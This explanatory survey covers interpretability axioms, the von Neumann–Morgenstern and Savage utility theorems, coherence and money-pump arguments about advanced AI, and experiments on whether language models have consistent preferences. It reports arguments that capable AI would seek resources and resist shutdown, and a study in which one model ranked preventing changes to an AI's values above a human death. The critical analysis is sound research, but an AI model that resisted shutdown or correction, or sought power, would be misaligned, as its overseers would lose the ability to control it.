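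Whether efficiency is worth having depends on what the scores are for. In the earlier loan example, efficiency and symmetry gave each fault ½ whether one fault was enough for a rejection or both were necessary. Removing each fault in turn distinguishes the two cases, because both faults score 0 if either is enough and 1 if both are necessary. But in a map of a network, scores of 0 would hide two connections that are each enough on their own, while scores of ½ would show both. Apollo Research wanted a map of strong and weak connections, so efficiency is a reasonable choice.

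Even there, when the researchers combined scores across inputs in the last step, they gave up the property that scores add up to the output. Scores of +3 and −3 on two inputs average to zero, so they squared the scores, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives 3. They found the combined scores workable.

### Axioms for a whole explanation

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but not what they compute. A mechanistic interpretation describes the computation, usually as a short program whose steps correspond to stages of the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for judging whether such a program is valid.

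Let *t* be the network and *h* the program, each divided into the same number of steps. Write *t*₁…ᵢ for the network's first *i* steps and *t*ᵣₑₛₜ for the steps after them. The function αᵢ translates the network's activations after step *i* into the program's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. For every step *i*, each of these equations must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input *x* drawn from a chosen distribution:

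1. Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(t₁…ᵢ(x)) = h₁…ᵢ(α₀(x)). After running from the start, the program is in the same state as the network.
2. Component equivalence: αᵢ(t₁…ᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t₁…ᵢ₋₁(x))). Starting from the network's previous state, one step of the program predicts the next state.
3. Prefix replaceability: t(x) = tᵣₑₛₜ(γᵢ(h₁…ᵢ(α₀(x)))). Substituting the program for the first *i* steps leaves the network's output unchanged.
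4. Component replaceability: t(x) = tᵣₑₛₜ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t₁…ᵢ₋₁(x))))). Substituting the program for step *i* alone leaves the output unchanged.

These axioms specify properties that anyone can test on a sample of inputs, and the result is an error rate ε instead of a yes or no. Unlike Shapley's axioms, they do not lead to a formula. The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input, so axiom 2 guarantees nothing about the chain.

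Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer they trained to solve 2-SAT problems. A formula such as "(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and (*x*₁ or not *x*₂)" is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every bracket true. The formulas had ten brackets and five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of them correctly. In their interpretation, the first layer parses the formula into brackets. In the second, 34 neurons check the formula against the 32 possible assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

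The parsing step predicted the network's state correctly on the entire test set. For the 34 neurons, the researchers compared two descriptions. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, which can also represent neurons that become less active when certain assignments satisfy the formula. The error rates are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

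| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of the neurons' state | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changed output after substituting the first two steps | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description predicts the neurons' behaviour less accurately, but substituting it changes the output less. A test based only on outputs would have favoured this less accurate account of the network's internals. The first two axioms are meant to detect such explanations, which reach the right output through the wrong steps.

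The axioms still leave the analyst a lot of freedom. There is no agreed limit for ε, and even the better description has an ε of 0.18. The low rates of changed outputs also depended on a translation γ that set active neurons to 2, although α counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, substitution changed the output for 13.5% of formulas with the simple lists and 24.9% with the trees.

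The analyst also decides when two states count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues checked a well-known explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The second step failed on essentially every input when they rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, but the match was perfect when they counted states as equal if they had identical effects on everything downstream. The second definition is defensible, but it makes the test of internal states close to another test of outputs.

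### Rival explanations that pass

Two incompatible explanations can both satisfy these axioms. Suppose a network computes 1/*x* at an intermediate step, but someone explains it as computing *x* there. Each number determines the other, so α and γ can convert between them, and the wrong explanation satisfies the axioms. Palumbo and colleagues show that the axioms can distinguish such cases if α and γ must be linear. But then whether an explanation passes depends on an assumption about how networks represent information, which the axioms don't justify.

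Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively, though they used other common criteria. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers tested each possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly.

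The researchers then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. A neuron with activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5 and an AND gate if it means above 1.5. They found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also searched the network for places that could implement two different formulas for XOR, and found 159 perfect matches, some for each formula. In these matches, swapping in internal values from another input changed the network's output exactly as the formula predicted.

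The totals probably include many near-duplicates, such as circuits that differ by one harmless edge. But the two formulas describe different calculations, and both fit. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem of multiple readings. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

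Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. But uniqueness does matter for some safety purposes. For example, removing a circuit to stop a harmful behaviour may fail if a second circuit can produce the same behaviour.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The choice of baseline mattered here too, as setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

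## Utility theorems and the claim that capable agents maximise expected utility

Utility theorems refer only to an agent's choices, so people can apply them to a system without understanding its circuits, or even before it exists. Some researchers have used them to argue that any sufficiently capable AI will act as an expected utility maximiser, and that such an agent would probably be dangerous.

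### How choices determine utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent that compares lotteries. If the agent finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as A, it is indifferent between them. If only the first holds, it strictly prefers A. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent strictly prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
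- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers A to B, it also strictly prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C, provided that C has the same probability (less than 1) in both.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.

Continuity rules out, for example, an outcome so terrible that the agent would give up a benefit to avoid any risk of it, however small.

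These axioms hold if and only if, for some utility function *u*, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU(L) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *x*ᵢ in the lottery *L*. It is easy to check that anyone who ranks lotteries this way satisfies the axioms. Proving the converse is harder, since the utilities have to be constructed from the preferences.

The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. For any outcome *x* in between, the utility is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between *x* for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The agent prefers the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and *x* when *p* is close to 0, and continuity ensures that it is indifferent at some *p* in between. Independence ensures that there is only one such *p*, because it makes a higher chance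 of the best outcome always better.

Suppose the possible prizes are a car, a bicycle and nothing, and the agent is indifferent between the bicycle and a 30% chance of the car. The utilities are then 1, 0.3 and 0. A lottery offers a 20% chance of the car, a 50% chance of the bicycle and a 30% chance of nothing. By independence, the agent is equally happy if a 30% chance of the car replaces the bicycle. That leaves a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 chance of the car and otherwise nothing. The lottery's expected utility is also 0.35, so the agent prefers it to getting the bicycle for certain. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent picks the lottery with the higher chance.

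The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 80 and adding 20 gives 100, 44 and 20, and all the comparisons stay the same. Two utility functions that fit the same preferences can differ only in scale and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Calling one outcome twice as good as another therefore has no meaning, although we can still say that the improvement from nothing to the bicycle is 30% as big as the improvement from nothing to the car.

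Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Savage's agent chooses between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If it would rather have a prize depend on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, it treats rain as more probable than heads. Comparing rain with sequences of coin tosses narrows the probability further. An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms, one of which corresponds to the independence axiom, acts as if it had a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility according to them.

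### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate independence. Both involve a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The first is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
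| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it is certain, and then D, because its prize is much larger than C's and its chance of winning is only slightly lower. But tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by independence they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

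No utility function fits the common pattern. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A requires 0.11 · u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 · u($5 million), and preferring D requires it to be smaller.

Someone who chose A and D could reply that drawing ticket 1 is worse under B, because they would know they had turned down a certain million. If "nothing, after refusing a certain million" is a different outcome from "nothing", the two choices are consistent with the axioms. This description may accurately capture what the person cares about, but describing outcomes in enough detail can make almost any pattern of choices consistent with the axioms.

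### From a theorem to a prediction

The theorem covers only agents that satisfy the axioms. It doesn't show that agents *ought* to satisfy them or that advanced AI systems *will*. Savage's reaction to the Allais choices shows that the axioms can fail to predict the choices of someone who accepts them as a standard of rationality. Savage at first chose A and D, contrary to the axioms, then decided that this was a mistake and changed the second choice.

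The prediction about AI goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2007 and 2008 that a system whose preferences don't fit expected utility has vulnerabilities that cause it to lose resources for no benefit. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove such vulnerabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the idea in several essays. In one of them, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that agents that depart from the theory defeat their own purposes, and that many different theorems point to this conclusion.

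The full argument has four steps:

1. Unless an agent's choices fit expected utility maximisation, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about, and better off in none, than another available strategy.
2. Advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Their choices will therefore fit expected utility maximisation.
4. Agents of that kind tend to pursue goals in dangerous ways, for example by acquiring resources and resisting shutdown.

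### Money pumps

The usual argument for the first step is a money pump. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose it will pay a cent for any swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays to swap for a quince, then for a pear, then for an apple, which leaves it with the fruit it started with and three cents less.

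This simple version works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows that the three offers are coming and that they stop if it refuses one. When it holds the quince, it can predict that accepting the pear will lead it to accept the apple too. It prefers the quince to the apple, so it keeps the quince, having paid one cent for a fruit it prefers. Philosophers have devised more elaborate sequences of offers that also work on agents with foresight.

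In a 2022 book on money pumps, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues for all four axioms. His argument for continuity shows that an agent that violates the axiom may pay a fixed price, say a cent, to eliminate a risk of disaster, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. Some people would consider that foolish, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return. The arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the case for all four axioms depends on completeness.

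An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, which differs from indifference in that a small bonus to one option may not settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will prefer whichever one comes with an extra cent. Someone who can't decide between a violin and a sailing boat may remain undecided when the violin comes with an extra ten dollars.

In the money pump for preferential gaps, the agent starts with the violin and ten dollars. It has no preference between these together and the boat, so it may trade them for the boat. It also has no preference between the boat and the violin alone, so it may then trade the boat for the violin. It ends up with the violin but without the ten dollars, which is strictly worse than what it started with.

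The agent *may* make both swaps, but its preferences don't require either. In the money pump for cyclic preferences, the agent wants to make each swap. With a preferential gap, a loss is guaranteed only if we assume that the agent treats the gap as permission to accept any trade, regardless of what it has turned down before.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley drew attention to this assumption in 2023, arguing that the "coherence theorems" people cite for the first step do not exist. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are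 all above zero. But it assumes two of the axioms in question, completeness and transitivity of the agent's preferences.

Thornley also proposed a policy that protects agents with preferential gaps, under which they never choose an option that is strictly worse than one they have already turned down. After swapping the violin and ten dollars for the boat, the agent refuses to swap the boat for the violin alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the violin to the boat.

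The policy provably never requires the agent to choose against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. An agent without that knowledge may still lose out, but this could be because of its ignorance rather than its preferences.

Yudkowsky replied that combining two money pumps with the complete class theorem would produce a coherence theorem. The first pump would rule out cycles. The second would exploit gaps in the agent's preferences by swapping goods in whichever direction completes a cycle, since an agent with no preference between two goods has no reason to refuse the swap. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles of strict preference, which is weaker than requiring transitivity, and that the policy blocks the second.

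Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of an agent that steers the future effectively and avoids dominated strategies, yet can't be described as a maximiser. He remarked that a rock also escapes the theorem, because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences can be arbitrarily powerful. Yudkowsky still wanted to know what such an agent would do differently.

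The difference is hard to see in a single sequence of choices. If the agent swaps the violin and ten dollars for the boat and then keeps the boat, an observer can describe it as valuing the boat most. If it keeps the violin on another day, the observer needs a different utility function. Across many choices, its insensitivity to small bonuses distinguishes it from a maximiser with fixed utilities. One commenter suggested that an agent with a single gap is almost a maximiser. Thornley agreed but noted that an agent with many gaps can behave quite differently. Thornley has since used such gaps in a proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown.

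Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. Shah gave a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every swap and can't be money-pumped, its preferences contain no cycles. This theorem is about avoiding losses, but it assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap. Shah argued that English summaries of theorems often leave out such assumptions. Leaving them out may be acceptable in a summary, but it doesn't justify the conclusion that avoiding dominated strategies requires expected utility maximisation. Thornley's objection to the first step therefore succeeds against the claim as stated. A weaker result still holds, which is that agents that avoid money pumps won't have certain kinds of cyclic preferences.

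### Will capable systems avoid dominated strategies?

Even a valid money pump affects an AI system only if something makes the system lose money. AI Impacts lists conditions under which the threat of a loss would lead an agent to reform itself. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic loss big enough to be worth attention, be able to change its preferences, and respond by making them more consistent. Developers could change the preferences instead, but they might just make them more like their own.

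The axioms cover every possible lottery, including ones no trader will ever offer. An AI that trades all day with well-informed opponents has good reason to remove exploitable patterns from its trading, but much less reason to have consistent preferences about situations it will never face. Satisfying the axioms everywhere would also take a lot of computation. With only 50 relevant yes-or-no facts, there are about a quadrillion possible states of the world, so a practical system has to rely on approximations.

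Sohl-Dickstein (2023) predicts the opposite of the second step. According to his "hot mess theory", more intelligent agents tend to behave *less* coherently, because acting only to maximise one utility function is an extremely strong constraint that becomes harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. But coherence in this everyday sense isn't the same as satisfying the axioms. Someone with thirty hobbies may seem scattered but trade them off consistently, and a single-minded investor may still violate the axioms by having cyclic preferences between three shares.

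We can reasonably expect capable systems to avoid large, frequent and obvious losses, but this doesn't show that they will satisfy the axioms in general. How far current language models satisfy the axioms is an empirical question.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Shah's best-known objection, from 2018, grants that advanced AI will fit expected utility maximisation and denies that anything dangerous follows. Let *h* be the entire history up to some moment and *a* the action the agent takes next. For any agent at all, define

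U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the action the agent takes at each step and 0 to every alternative. The agent's behaviour maximises this function. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function, and so does an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Since every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that an AI maximises one gives us no information about what it will do.

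The same device works for the agent with cyclic preferences. It might want exactly the sequence apple, quince, pear, apple, and willingly pay three cents for it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, because the traveller wanted the trip.

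The objection depends on letting utility depend on the whole history of the world. If utility can depend only on the final state, some behaviour fits only a trivial utility function. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses this setting to answer common confusions about coherence. Suppose an agent can choose either of two rooms at its last step, and always moves to the one it isn't in. If only the final room matters, moving from the kitchen to the hall maximises utility only if the hall is at least as good as the kitchen, and moving from the hall to the kitchen does so only if the kitchen is at least as good as the hall. The agent can therefore be maximising utility only if it is indifferent between the rooms.

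But then someone has to explain why an AI would care only about final states. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concluded that Shah was broadly right, although Ngo later lost confidence in the post's two definitions of coherence. In the real world, an agent never faces exactly the same state twice, so it is hard to show that its preferences over states are contradictory, and if its preferences are over entire histories, it can't contradict itself at all.

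Defenders of the original argument reply that developers reward systems for results, so a system that ran in circles for its own sake would score badly and training would remove that tendency. This is a good reason to expect an AI to pursue outcomes, but as Shah has pointed out, it comes from how people build AI, not from the utility theorem. Shah does think that people are likely to build goal-directed agents.

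In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but thinks that any system worth modelling as a maximiser will seem goal-directed. The twitching robot's utility function is just a list of its twitches, so calling the robot a maximiser doesn't help anyone predict it. But "it is trying to win" is a short description of a chess program that predicts its moves in positions nobody has seen before. This explains which maximisers people should worry about, but doesn't show that advanced AI systems will be among them.

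Shah's objection therefore shows that the fourth step does not follow from the third without a further premise about what AI systems care about.

### Pressure towards goals

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising something, but argues that coherence is still relevant to what AI systems will do. Shah's argument is about logical possibility, and coherence could make some behaviour much less likely without making it impossible. Grace also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit its behaviour.

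In one of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership worse than the original. If the assistant's internal preferences are for a good membership and for saving money, it has failed by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted precisely this series of purchases.

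The pressure may work through the agent reforming its own preferences, developers selecting more coherent systems, or coherent agents outcompeting others. Grace expects an agent that changes for such reasons to become a less conflicted version of what it was. For example, an agent that is indifferent to swapping a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones might settle on twelve, but is unlikely to start caring about one exact sequence of swaps. A less conflicted agent will also tend to pursue its aims more forcefully, because it wastes less effort working against itself.

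This is a plausible reply to the triviality objection, but it replaces a proof with a tendency of unknown strength. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years and still make the Allais choices. AI Impacts says that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. The pressure also applies only to systems that already have something like preferences, so it can't explain why a system would have them. And Grace acknowledges that it isn't clear why an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. An agent with the cyclic fruit preferences would have to give up one of them, which could mean choosing the fruit it now considers worse.

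A goal-directed maximiser also needn't seek power. An agent might want only to finish today's crossword and not care what happens afterwards. The usual reason to expect danger anyway is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would have reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of this thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. Even if every AI system satisfied all four axioms, an argument from utility theorems to the disempowerment of humanity would still need such a defence.

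## Do language models have preferences that fit a utility function?

Researchers can ask a language model far more questions about its preferences than they could ask a person, so they can check the utility axioms more thoroughly. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models and concluded that the larger ones have coherent preferences. Later studies mostly agree that models rank outcomes consistently when the question stays the same. But the rankings often change with the question, and the most direct test so far found no sign that models work harder for outcomes they rank highly.

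### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked every question in both orders and repeated each prompt ten times. Because there were 124,750 possible pairs, they used a program to choose which to ask about, favouring pairs that seemed close in value and outcomes that had appeared in few questions.

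Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, which allows for noise. In this model, the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

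where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is ½, the language model picks *x* 84% of the time. A program finds the averages and variances that best fit the answers, then predicts choices that it hasn't seen. These predictions were more accurate for larger models.

The researchers also drew random triples of outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the largest models, this happened less than 1% of the time. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices across three pairs are cycles. The low rate is good evidence that these models' preferences are transitive for questions in this format.

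The scale of the fitted utilities comes from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from choices between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100. The two scales may differ, so Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The gap was smaller in larger models, so they came closer to expected utility.

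The researchers fitted a curve to the utility GPT-4o assigned to saving different numbers of people, and calculated that the model would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They warn that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

### Decisiveness is not completeness

Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness. They measured how confidently a model chose between outcomes, averaged over many pairs, and found that larger models were more confident. But a model indifferent between all 500 outcomes would satisfy completeness and still get the lowest possible score.

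A preferential gap violates completeness, but a forced choice hides gaps because the model has to name an option. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was option A. It chose the money when the amount rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference, and they show that the utilities fit better if such answers count as a 50–50 split.

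A preferential gap would produce the same answers as indifference and the same improvement in fit. To tell the two apart, a tester could offer $3,100. A model that was indifferent at $3,000 should take the money, while a model with a gap might still answer "A". The amounts in the example are too far apart for this test.

Other studies treat the completeness axiom just as indirectly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) counted any reply that named neither option as half a vote for each, so even a refusal to compare them counted as indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) defined completeness as the probability that the reply is one of the permitted labels, which measures whether a model follows the format. None of these tests could show that a model's preferences are complete in the sense the utility theorems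 require.

### Direct tests of the axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tests language models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and scores them by the share of their decisions that comply. Models that reasoned in writing before answering scored higher than models that answered at once, across several model families and sizes. Steering a model towards an emotion such as fear lowered its score slightly, and stronger steering lowered it more.

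Some of the benefit of reasoning may come from arithmetic. Several of the tasks stated a clear goal, and a model that reasons can calculate which option serves that goal better. When the small model Qwen3-4B reasoned before choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. This behaviour fits the axioms very well, but we can't infer from it whether the model has stable preferences when there is nothing to calculate.

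Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments and answer with a single label. A language model gives each possible next word a score *u* and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Economists use the same formula for noisy human choices, with *u* as the utility of each option, so Buchanan and Foster could read "utilities" directly from models whose internals are public. This works for any single prompt, much as any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the informative test is whether the scores stay the same when the menu changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

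The models' choices did not entirely fit a utility function. Their rankings were transitive or very nearly so, but moving an option to another position, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse, changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These changes rarely reversed a choice unless the model was already close to indifferent. All twelve models were risk-averse, unlike Qwen3-4B in the test by Tak and colleagues, perhaps because the twelve had no chance to reason first.

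Choices about morality were less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. The study used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

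In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles fitted the choices, meaning that the model gave at least half of its probability to the higher-ranked option in each of the 21 pairs. Coin flips would pass this test in only about one set in 400, so the models' choices do have structure. But only 8 sets passed when the threshold was 90%, and 6 of those were from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the two acts changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. All five models answered without reasoning, and the findings of Tak and colleagues suggest that reasoning might have helped.

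Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging sets of choices can create a ranking that none of the sets contains. An invented example with three options shows how. Each percentage is how often the model picks the option named first.

| | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the reversed order, this cycle runs the other way. Yet the averages rank A above B and B above C, with no cycle. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the real data, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same moral ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the 12 sets it was averaged from.

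Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders, so their low rate of circular preferences may partly result from the averaging. This matters less for the largest models they tested, which usually chose the same outcome in both orders.

### Changing the question changes the utilities

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording mattered and found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put pages of unrelated code in front. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead. Its five models made the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

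The broad order of 50 outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. This is partly because the list included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which any sensible ranking would place far apart. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Outcomes involving human lives, animals and the model's own survival moved most. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

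Exchange rates were even less stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the typical pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The ratio between a human life and a large sum of money typically varied by a factor of 1.9. Anyone who claims that a model values one life as much as ten others therefore needs to state the context of the measurement.

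The models could still have utility functions. An outcome described in a Reddit post could count as different from the same outcome described in a school essay, just as "nothing, after refusing a certain million" can differ from "nothing" in the Allais choices. A model might also be predicting what a Reddit poster would say, and Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. But a utility function that depends on the task is much less useful for prediction, because a measurement in one setting may not hold in another.

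Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that language models gave inconsistent answers when asked for the same quantity in two ways. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

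Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another. If the flights cost $300 and $350, the person gains $100 from the first and $150 from the second. When asked how much the second flight's price would have to rise to make the person indifferent between the two, a consistent model should therefore answer $50.

The researchers looked for one dollar value per item that would reproduce a model's average answers to both kinds of question. They tested each model on nine groups of questions, and five models failed on all nine. Qwen 3.6 failed on only four, but it had the largest errors on hotels, so it probably passed the others because its answers were noisier. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, its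 answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

These answers are estimates of somebody else's preferences, so they reveal little about what the models prefer. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people are inconsistent about prices too. The result matters most for software that uses a language model to estimate what a user wants and then optimises those estimates.

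Medical decisions allow a different kind of test, because a doctor's choice depends on both the probability of illness and how bad each kind of error would be. Someone who considers a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the illness whenever its probability exceeds 20%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability and the decision separately, then calculated which weighting of the two errors best explained the decisions. The models were fairly but not perfectly consistent. But they had trouble adopting a different weighting on request, and they described their own poorly, so a user can't reliably learn a model's weighting just by asking.

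### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

In the usual argument that a utility maximiser would be dangerous, the maximiser acts to bring about what it prefers. A model that picks "A" in a questionnaire has only stated a preference. Mazeika and colleagues went a little further by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but these answers were still only statements about what they would choose.

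Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences affect how well a model does a job. They first repeated the measurement on seven models, using four kinds of outcomes: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. For a given group, saving more members almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

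The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers compared pairs of entries whose prompts differed only in the promised outcome. One outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing the promise.

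Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method for other comparisons to check that something could change the quality of the work.

| Comparison | First entry wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
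| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

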